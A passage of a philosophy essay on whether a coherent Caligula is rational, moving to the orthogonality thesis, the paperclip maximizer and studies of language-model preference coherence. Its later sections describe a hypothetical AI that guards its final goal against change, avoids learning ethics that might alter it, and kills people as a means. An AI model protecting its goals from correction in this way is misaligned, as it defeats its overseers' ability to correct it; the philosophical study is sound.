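The reply works less well for the Tuesday man, since what he feels on Tuesdays is part of the dispute. Chappell tried to remove this doubt with a purified case in which the man's pain feels the same every day. A reader who commented on *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* agreed that this man seemed irrational, but admitted filling in details that the story leaves open, some of which might be impossible. Street also filled in details when she made Indy calm. If gaps in the story make the critic's intuition less reliable, they also make the reassurance that Street's readers feel about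 Indy less reliable.

### Would evolution have given us these judgments anyway?

Street's evolutionary argument for constructivism also bears on these intuitions, because it suggests that people would have them whether or not they were accurate. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses it against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

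Street starts with judgments that people in most cultures make: that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment and shun those who harm them. She then reverses each one, arguing that a creature that took danger as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon be dead or childless. She thinks natural selection shaped simpler tendencies rather than the judgments themselves, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that our considered judgments grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved like social insects, she suggests, we might value our own survival only as far as it served the group. She admits that the biology is speculative and that her conclusion depends on its being roughly right.

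Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, our values would match those truths only by extreme luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. Reflection doesn't help, because we can test a value only by relying on other values, which selection also shaped. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

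Alternatively, realists can say that our ancestors did better because they could recognize these truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival is better. On the rival hypothesis, evaluative judgments helped our ancestors because they linked situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. A parent who feels that her child's danger calls for action will protect the child whether or not the feeling matches an independent truth. Since this explanation doesn't need the truths, Street thinks we should leave them out.

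The same reasoning applies to the eccentrics. We would expect natural selection to make us feel horror at a neighbour who enjoys hurting people, at someone who starves when food is plentiful and at someone who doesn't mind being injured on one day of each week. So our horror is weak evidence that the eccentrics are ignoring an independent truth.

Street can still say that broken bones are bad, because she ties truths about value to the attitudes we have, however we came to have them. Her argument counts only against the claim that agony gives a reason even to someone whose values would never count it as one. But the student needs that claim to use Caligula against subjectivism.

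### Pain as the realist's best case

Realists often answer that pain, at least, is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies by considering two definitions of pain. If pain need not be something the sufferer is inclined to stop, we can imagine a patient with a broken leg whose new drug makes him enjoy the sensation. He may have other reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. If a sensation is a pain only when the sufferer is inclined to stop it, then what makes it bad depends partly on the sufferer's attitude.

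Parfit can accept this last conclusion. He held that Joan's agony depends on how she will react to it next year, not on what she cares about today. Caligula's prisoner is already reacting, though stopping would serve nothing Caligula cares about. Street's argument about pain shows that agony depends on someone minding it, but leaves open whether someone must care about the agony to have a reason to prevent it.

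### How objectivists answer the evolutionary argument

Parfit replied that we can use our beliefs about value to check whether evolution misled us. We know that pain is bad, and evolution led us to believe it, so on this point evolution led us to the truth. Street rejected this reply in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of essays about Parfit edited by Peter Singer. As Sepielli explains in his review of the collection, she objects that Parfit relies on the judgments whose reliability is in question.

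Street compares the realist to someone who feels sure she has won a lottery but can give no reason except that she bought a ticket. In a passage quoted in *Moral Lottery* (2011), she says that realists believe countless coherent systems of value are mistaken, and that different causes could have led us to accept any of them. Asked why they think their own system is one of the correct ones, realists can only repeat that it is.

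Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, answers that nobody can, without begging the question, justify anything to a person who questions everything. The realist should aim to show that, if her beliefs are true, it is no mystery that she reached them. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) adds that we can test any small group of our beliefs against the rest without doubting them all at once. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* reports Vavova's argument that Street's reasoning leads to scepticism about everything. If we may not use moral beliefs to check our moral faculties, it seems we may not use our senses to check our senses either. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, finds two arguments in Street's work. He thinks realists can easily answer the one about evolution, and that the harder one is about how to justify any basic faculty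 without circularity.

Chappell's answer doesn't satisfy Sepielli. We can explain why eyesight is reliable about tables and chairs, and we would trust it less if we couldn't. He asks why ethics should be different.

Caligula illustrates the difficulty, because his values are one of the losing tickets in Street's lottery. He can say that suffering is good, that his upbringing led him to believe so, and that he was therefore lucky in his upbringing. His defence is as consistent as Chappell's. A realist can reply that consistency isn't enough, and that it also matters whether a system of beliefs fits the facts. If realism is true, this reply is correct, but someone undecided between realism and Street's view cannot use it to raise her credence in either.

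Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose a compromise in the same collection. They think evolution undermines our confidence in reasons of self-interest but not in impartial moral reasons, which they believe we grasp through a general ability to reason. If they are right, the student should keep much of her confidence about Caligula's victims and lose some about the anorexic and the Tuesday man, who harm themselves. That would be surprising, since many philosophers find it easier to doubt that Caligula has a reason to be kind than to doubt that a person has a reason to avoid her own agony. Sepielli thinks they have not explained how natural selection could have given us this ability to reason.

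### A reason that could never move him

Objectivists also have to explain what it means for Caligula to have a reason not to torture if he could think perfectly clearly forever and never act on that reason. Williams doubted that such a claim would still mean anything. It seems to express only our disapproval of him.

An objectivist may compare reasons for desire to reasons for belief. A man who is certain that the earth is flat has reason to believe otherwise, even if no evidence will ever change his mind. But the comparison is imperfect, because that evidence counts against something he accepts as true. Caligula's love of suffering does not commit him to any claim that his victims' screams could count against, unless wanting something for its own sake involves taking it to be worth wanting. Many objectivists think it does, and Humeans deny it.

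Stephen Darwall accepts a limited form of the objection. On his view, as Sepielli reports it, an act is morally required of someone only if he would be blameworthy for omitting it without an excuse. He is blameworthy only if he can hold himself to account, and he can do that only if he is capable of being moved. A Caligula who could never be moved would then have no moral obligation to stop. Sepielli suggests that we could instead say he has the obligation but his incapacity excuses him. Most people would probably hesitate to excuse Caligula on the ground that he is too cruel to care.

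How we could know about such reasons is a separate problem. Parfit thought that we can respond to them but that they cannot cause anything, including our responses. So on his view, the fact that agony gives Joan a reason does not cause anyone to believe that it does. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he compared truths about reasons to those of mathematics and logic, which we also know without being causally affected by them. Ethics is therefore not the only subject with this problem, but philosophers of mathematics have not agreed on a solution.

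The main costs of the two views are these:

| | Objectivist | Humean constructivist |
|---|---|---|
| Caligula's victims | Their pain gives him a reason to stop | Their pain gives him no reason to stop |
| Joan's button | She has a reason to press it | She has no reason to press it |
| Whether reflection could reveal the reason to the agent | Not always | Always, in principle, since it follows from her own values |
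| How others know what reasons she has | By judgments about value that evolution influenced | By learning what she values and working out what follows |

The problems with objectivism are mostly things it leaves unexplained, while constructivism implies verdicts that nearly everyone finds hard to accept. People often keep beliefs they cannot yet explain, as mathematicians did when they went on trusting arithmetic while philosophers disagreed about what numbers are. But the comparison with arithmetic favours objectivists only if the judgment about Caligula is nearly as secure as arithmetic, and Street's argument about evolution was meant to show that it isn't.

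### Whether anything would matter

Parfit made a broader charge against Street and others who deny that there are irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about reasons that we cannot restate as facts about what people want or about anything else in nature. He wrote in *On What Matters* (in the second volume, according to Retallick), "If there were no such normative truths, nothing would matter". He thought that he would then also have wasted much of his life.

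In "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", her essay in Singer's collection, Street accepts that nothing matters in Parfit's sense, independently of what anyone values, but denies that this is the sense we need. She holds that things matter because there are creatures to whom they matter. She adds that on her view people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the woman who wanted the chili was. Parfit had criticized Williams for treating internalism as a claim about what the word "reason" means, whereas Street wants to discuss it as a claim about what reasons people have.

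R. M. Hare once hosted a Swiss student who had read Albert Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and the student found that he was concerned about many things. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane (2017) considers the possibility that Hare was right that nothing matters objectively but wrong about what "matters" means. If it means "matters objectively", then nothing matters, whether or not we care.

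Parfit's charge that nothing matters on Street's view therefore needs a premise about what mattering is, and Street rejects that premise. She already accepts that nothing matters in his sense. The charge has more force when applied to a particular case. Street holds that the prisoner's agony matters to the prisoner and to us. Parfit wanted to add that Caligula is wrong not to care about it, but Street cannot say this unless something in Caligula's own values supports it.

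Larry Temkin, another contributor, thinks Parfit ignored intermediate possibilities, in which values depend on minds or vary between groups but are still much more robust than a passing whim. Temkin also argues that Parfit's life would not have been wasted even if his theory were false. Sepielli suspects that Parfit feared losing protection against an indifferent universe, rather than any technical property of normative truths.

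Parfit also argued that believing in irreducibly normative truths is the safer choice. If there are such truths, he wrote in *On What Matters*, one of them is that we ought to believe in them. If there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe, so nobody who believes in them believes something she ought not to. Street would reject this last step, because she thinks people can have reasons for belief without irreducibly normative truths. Even if the argument worked, it would give the student no evidence that there are such truths, and so no reason to change her 0.6.

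Disagreement itself may be evidence, though, and Parfit worried about it more than most. He tried to show that Nietzsche, who saw value in suffering, did not really disagree with him about it, but Andrew Huddleston argues in the collection that the disagreement was real. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit wrote that if we cannot resolve a disagreement with people who seem as likely as we are to be right, we may have strong reason to doubt ourselves. He argued there that he had resolved his main disagreements with Railton and Gibbard about the nature of ethics. He did not reach agreement with Street, so by his own standard each of them had reason to be less sure that the other was wrong.

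## From a coherent Caligula to a coherent paperclip maximizer

Parfit and Street disagreed about whether a coherent Caligula has reason to stop, but both assumed that such a person is possible. Writers on artificial intelligence have assumed something similar about Clippy, a robot whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If consistency and good information are enough to make Caligula rational, it is hard to see why they wouldn't make a machine rational too.

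### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an artificial mind need not share any human concern. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi, or making paperclips. The sand-counter resembles Rawls's grass-counter, except that it need not enjoy counting. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build machines with simple goals like these than machines with human-like values.

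Bostrom's general claim is the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind and a dim one could have nearly any goal in common. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, where each point stands for a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis doesn't imply that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer, or that it would be easy to give a very intelligent machine a chosen goal.

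A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself stupid. Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also sets aside goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what they were. The goal of making paperclips raises none of these problems.

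Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Suppose a human society had a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to design an efficient machine that pursued some particular goal. For example, a powerful being might threaten to destroy everybody if they fail, but promise never to switch the machine on. Someone who denies Armstrong's claim has to say that the society would fail, and that neither training nor evolution could produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He admits that they all follow from the single claim that no such machine can exist, so they show how much the denier is claiming but aren't separate evidence against the denial.

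The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more directly in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to grow food. The same planning would serve an agent that made paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient, or blind to anything we can see. The example shows that the planning would be no harder. But the people in it care about the money, so it doesn't show that an agent could keep caring about paperclips for their own sake no matter how much it learned.

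Yudkowsky expects the goal to last because the agent would protect it. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that he would kill them if he took it. Clippy would refuse to turn itself into a philanthropist because philanthropists make fewer paperclips, and Caligula would refuse a pill that made him kind. Bostrom agrees that most agents would have reason to keep their final goals, but he allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that possible partners will trust it.

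Bostrom considers Parfit's Tuesday man as a possible objection to his thesis. If the man's indifference is irrational, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent could not share it, and there would be some goals that such agents could not have. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. His thesis requires only that the man need not be unintelligent, since someone could predict and plan perfectly while lacking the sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality may require. For this reason, he stated the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality.

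### The argument from Caligula to Clippy

Bostrom could leave rationality out because he wanted to know what machines might do. Anyone who has called Caligula rational has to face the question that Bostrom avoided:

1. Caligula is fully informed and his attitudes are coherent, so he is rational.
2. Nothing that makes him rational depends on his being human.
3. A paperclip maximizer could meet the same conditions.
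4. So it would be rational too.

Clippy's preferences are consistent. If the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it, Clippy ranks gambles by their expected number of paperclips. It prefers a 60 per cent chance of a million paperclips to half a million for certain, because the gamble's expected number is 600,000. As long as there is some limit to how many it could make, it satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its single goal also gives it as much unity as the grass-counter has. *Superintelligence 9* quotes John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, as saying that the idea of such a machine seemed logically consistent at first glance.

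An objectivist's response depends on what "rational" means in the first step. If it means structurally rational, she can accept the whole argument and add that Caligula and Clippy both ignore strong reasons. If it means substantively rational, she will reject the first step, because Caligula's victims give him a reason to stop. A Humean recognizes only the structural sense, so he has no objection to the first step. Both therefore treat Caligula and Clippy alike, and anyone who wants to accept one case and reject the other has to find a relevant difference between a human being and a machine.

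Dorsey's theory ties people's reasons to humanity's shared evaluative nature, so it can give Caligula a reason to leave his victims alone. A machine doesn't share human nature, so Clippy has no such reason. Perhaps unexpectedly, the theory therefore implies that Clippy does better than Caligula at acting on its reasons.

On Fehige's account, a person's ends depend on what she would be pleased to imagine. Caligula delights in the thought of his victims' pain. Clippy, the paperclip maximizer, may feel nothing when it represents a mountain of paperclips, and in that case it has no ends to pursue rationally. This account therefore lets someone accept that Caligula could be rational while denying that an unfeeling machine could be. It doesn't rule out a rational machine that delights in the thought of paperclips, unless there is some further reason why no machine could feel.

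It is also unclear whether Clippy values anything in Street's sense, which requires taking some things to be good or to call for a response. Yudkowsky describes Clippy as asking only the factual question of which action would result in the most paperclips. Clippy never asks whether paperclips are good or making them is justified. When it takes a person apart for her atoms, it is not disagreeing with her about the value of human life. On this description, Clippy has a goal but may value nothing, and Street could say that it has no more reason to make paperclips than a cruise missile has to reach its target.

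But Street doesn't think valuing requires reflection, as her example of a man jumping out of a lorry's way shows. If valuing did require asking questions about justification, a Caligula who never asked them would lose his reasons too. The argument also works if the machine is merely possible. If a maximizer treated every chance to make a paperclip as counting in favour of an act, Street would presumably have to say about it what she says about Caligula. She could hardly dismiss it as far-fetched, since she accepts hypothetical cases as tests of a theory.

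The remaining doubt is whether a machine could have attitudes at all. A system without any can be neither consistent nor inconsistent. Armstrong informally treats an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A thermostat does this with room temperature, but nobody thinks it is coherent in the way Caligula is. Bostrom even allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and he counts this as one way the orthogonality thesis could be true. The argument from Caligula would fail in that case, because the system could cover the earth with paperclips without having the desires that would make it an eccentric.

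Functionalists think that a belief or desire is whatever plays the right role in guiding behaviour, so they will not doubt that a machine can have them. A machine that models the world, compares plans and steers towards the same outcome in many situations has states that play those roles. Philosophers who think that desire requires consciousness can accept that a coherent Caligula is possible while denying that an unconscious Clippy has any desires.

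### What tests of language models show

Researchers have begun to test whether actual AI systems have anything like coherent preferences, mostly by studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which each model would prefer, and fitted a utility to every description. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three descriptions formed a circle like Francene's.

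The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains this. If so, the agreement resembles the accidental kind that Smith thought insufficient, since models trained on different text might have agreed on something else.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values*, 2026) think such tests make coherence too easy, because someone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning how the chooser would treat new ones. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For each of 100 statements, they had one model write three weaker and three stronger versions, and another check that the seven formed a clear order. They then had the tested models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair.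 A model passed on a statement if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

Across 16 models and settings, the pass rate averaged 59.5 per cent. It ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a model that had only the first stage of training, to 80.1 per cent. When the models had to choose directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the stronger one about 97 per cent of the time, so they understood the order. Yet a model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth and still choose the fourth more often when each was compared with some other statement. The test is strict, since a single dip counts as a failure, and most of the results rose overall.

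Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model passed 74.3 per cent of the time and the largest 58.6 per cent when both could reason before answering. Without reasoning, the largest passed only 41.3 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a related failure. Every model tested broke a rule that its choices would follow if they came from a single ranking plus independent random noise. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

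Even if a model's choices are consistent, it may not pursue what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for an imaginary competition. If a model's piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake. Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so they had been able to do better.

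A model that ranks an outcome high but does nothing extra to bring it about may not value it, by the standard Street applied to the woman who saw no reason to fly to Rome. Perhaps the models treated the sponsor as fictional, but they did write worse when the prize was plainly harmful.

These studies hardly affect the four steps. The argument is that a paperclip maximizer *could* be coherent, and language models with incoherent preferences are no more evidence against that than people with incoherent preferences are against the possibility of a coherent Caligula. If a future model passed every test of coherence, the same philosophers would still disagree about whether it wanted anything.

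### Would a superintelligence see through its goal?

Some people find it obvious that Clippy, an agent devoted to paperclips, is not rational. If they are right, and Clippy could meet every condition that Caligula meets, then meeting those conditions doesn't make Caligula rational either. An objectivist can therefore use Clippy as another counterexample to subjectivism. But the judgment about Clippy probably comes from the same intuition as the judgments about the other eccentrics, so it adds little to them.

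Other critics argue that a fully rational person would notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would stop being indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. A superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, should likewise notice that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and change its goal. They say it would need to know a lot of mathematics to be dangerous, and since mathematical truths cannot be observed either, it would be odd if it missed the truths about value. They add that evolution shaped our minds for reproduction, yet we worked out that Tuesday indifference is irrational.

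Objectivists have reason to be wary of this argument. Parfit's agony argument depends on Joan, whose indifference survives ideal deliberation. An objectivist who relies on that argument can't also hold that enough knowledge and good reasoning would always remove such indifference. Objectivists could say that a superintelligence would have an insight into reasons that Joan lacks, but then they have to explain why being good at engineering or strategy would bring that insight.

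Mathematics is not a close comparison either. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky observes that "reality hits back" at predictions based on a wrong belief, but that nothing similar happens to an agent with a strange goal. An engineer who can't do arithmetic builds bridges that fall down, while a maximizer that doesn't care about happiness can build factories that work perfectly. People also discover mathematical truths that have no effect on bridges, but they do so largely by working out what is consistent, and Clippy is already consistent.

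A critic who wants to get from "this goal is irrational" to "no superintelligence would pursue it" therefore needs several further premises:

1. Some things are worth wanting whatever an agent already wants, and paperclips are not among them.
2. The kind of intelligence that makes a machine powerful is enough to discover this.
3. An agent that discovered it would come to want those things.
4. The new desires would outweigh the old goal.
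5. The change would come before the agent had protected its goal or done serious damage.
6. What it then wanted would be safe for human beings.

Bostrom replies to several of these in his paper. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might be excellent at planning but unable to understand them. And an agent that did acquire a motivating belief might still follow a stronger desire it already had, as a smoker may know why he should stop and still light another cigarette.

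Yudkowsky rejects the third premise, which he calls universalist moral internalism. He thinks Clippy could predict very accurately everything people would say about right and wrong without being moved to act on any of it. The fifth premise conflicts with his example of Gandhi and the pill. If Clippy expected that studying ethics would lead it to make fewer paperclips, it would have a reason to avoid the subject or guard against the effect.

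The sixth premise is easy to overlook. In another essay, Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with unlimited power would also have a use for our atoms, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. If utilitarianism were true, a machine that discovered this might replace us with something that could be happier. A critic who gives each of the six premises a probability of 0.8, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of about 0.26.

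So an objectivist can think Clippy is as irrational as any agent could be and still regard it as possible and dangerous. Yudkowsky points out that redefining "intelligent" to exclude paperclip maximizers would not change their abilities, so a machine that could enclose a star to collect its energy would still be able to.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't help the subjectivist much either. If Clippy never considers what is justified, its devotion to paperclips is no evidence that making them is as well justified as helping people. Caligula helps the subjectivist more here, because he has considered whether his policy is worth following and endorsed it.

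### Comparing the eccentrics

Clippy, Caligula and the Tuesday man differ in ways that affect how much our reactions to them can tell us.

| | Caligula | The Tuesday man | Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Other people's pain delights him | In Chappell's version, he suffers on Tuesdays as on any other day | Perhaps none |
| Origin | Human, but otherwise unexplained | A "bare fact" in Parfit's story | People built or trained it, perhaps making a mistake |
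| Final desires | One | Those of an ordinary hedonist, with one exception | One |
| How far we can imagine it | We understand cruelty but resist sharing it | Easily, except on Tuesdays | We can follow its plans but may find no point of view to take up |

A coherent Clippy is easier to believe in than a coherent Caligula, mainly because of their different origins. Evolution gave human beings many motives, so we suspect that a man described as caring only about suffering has other desires that the story leaves out. We have little reason to suspect this of Clippy, because a designer could build it without other motives. Clippy is therefore a better test than Caligula of whether coherence alone makes an agent rational, provided that Clippy is an agent.

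Clippy's lack of feeling makes the test harder to interpret. People who say that Clippy has no reason to make paperclips may mean that paperclips are worthless, or that nothing matters to a machine. The first judgment supports objectivism, but a subjectivist can accept the second by saying that Clippy has no desires and so has no reasons. Caligula and the Tuesday man plainly have desires, so they don't raise this difficulty.

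We also tend to assume that the machine's inner life is like our own. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Someone who imagines that Clippy must be bored, or would see that its work is pointless if it paused, may be making the same mistake.

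Clippy's goal is also much less objectionable in itself than Caligula's. Carlsmith describes law-abiding people who are kind to their neighbours but spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Most of the horror at the paperclip maximizer must then come from its killing everyone, which is a means to its goal.

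Caligula can't have a harmless counterpart of this sort, because he wants other people to suffer. Carlsmith distinguishes preferences for things that are "actively evil" from preferences for things that are "merely meaningless". An objectivist could use this distinction to say that there is strong reason against Caligula's end but simply no reason for Clippy's. She could then tolerate the paperclip collectors as easily as Rawls tolerated his grass-counter, and reserve her strongest criticism for a maximizer that takes people apart.

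### Whether human values would agree

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by values even slightly different from ours would contain almost nothing worthwhile. For instance, a powerful machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single excellent experience. Two agents with different values can act alike in everyday life but very differently if they can rearrange the whole universe.

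Carlsmith asks why this argument shouldn't apply to humans. Some of his friends think that endless bliss, or life in an experience machine, would be perfectly good. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be to Yudkowsky roughly what the paperclip maximizer is to everybody. One could reply that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which is the weak form of convergence. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

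His best example compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who only want to minimize suffering. The two groups read the same books and argue in the same style, and both would save a child from a fire. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before running to opposite ends of the map.

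The example is stronger than most against weak convergence, because neither party is ignorant, ill or cruel. It resembles Smith's dispute between Shinger and Shcanlon, except that the parties begin much closer together. But it shows only that such people disagree now, after a good deal of thought, not that they would still disagree with full information, which might include a much better grasp of what extreme bliss and extreme suffering are like. Nobody can give people full information to find out, so the hypotheses that human beings would agree and that they wouldn't are both undefended.

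Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people are paperclip maximizers to one another. He thinks many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would, and he doubts several of the assumptions that make small differences in values look so dangerous. He also attributes much of the danger to the possibility that a single agent gains unlimited power, which would be alarming whatever the agent was. People with different values already live together, partly because laws and other people's power prevent any of them from remaking the world to suit themselves. So they rarely learn how much their ideal worlds differ.
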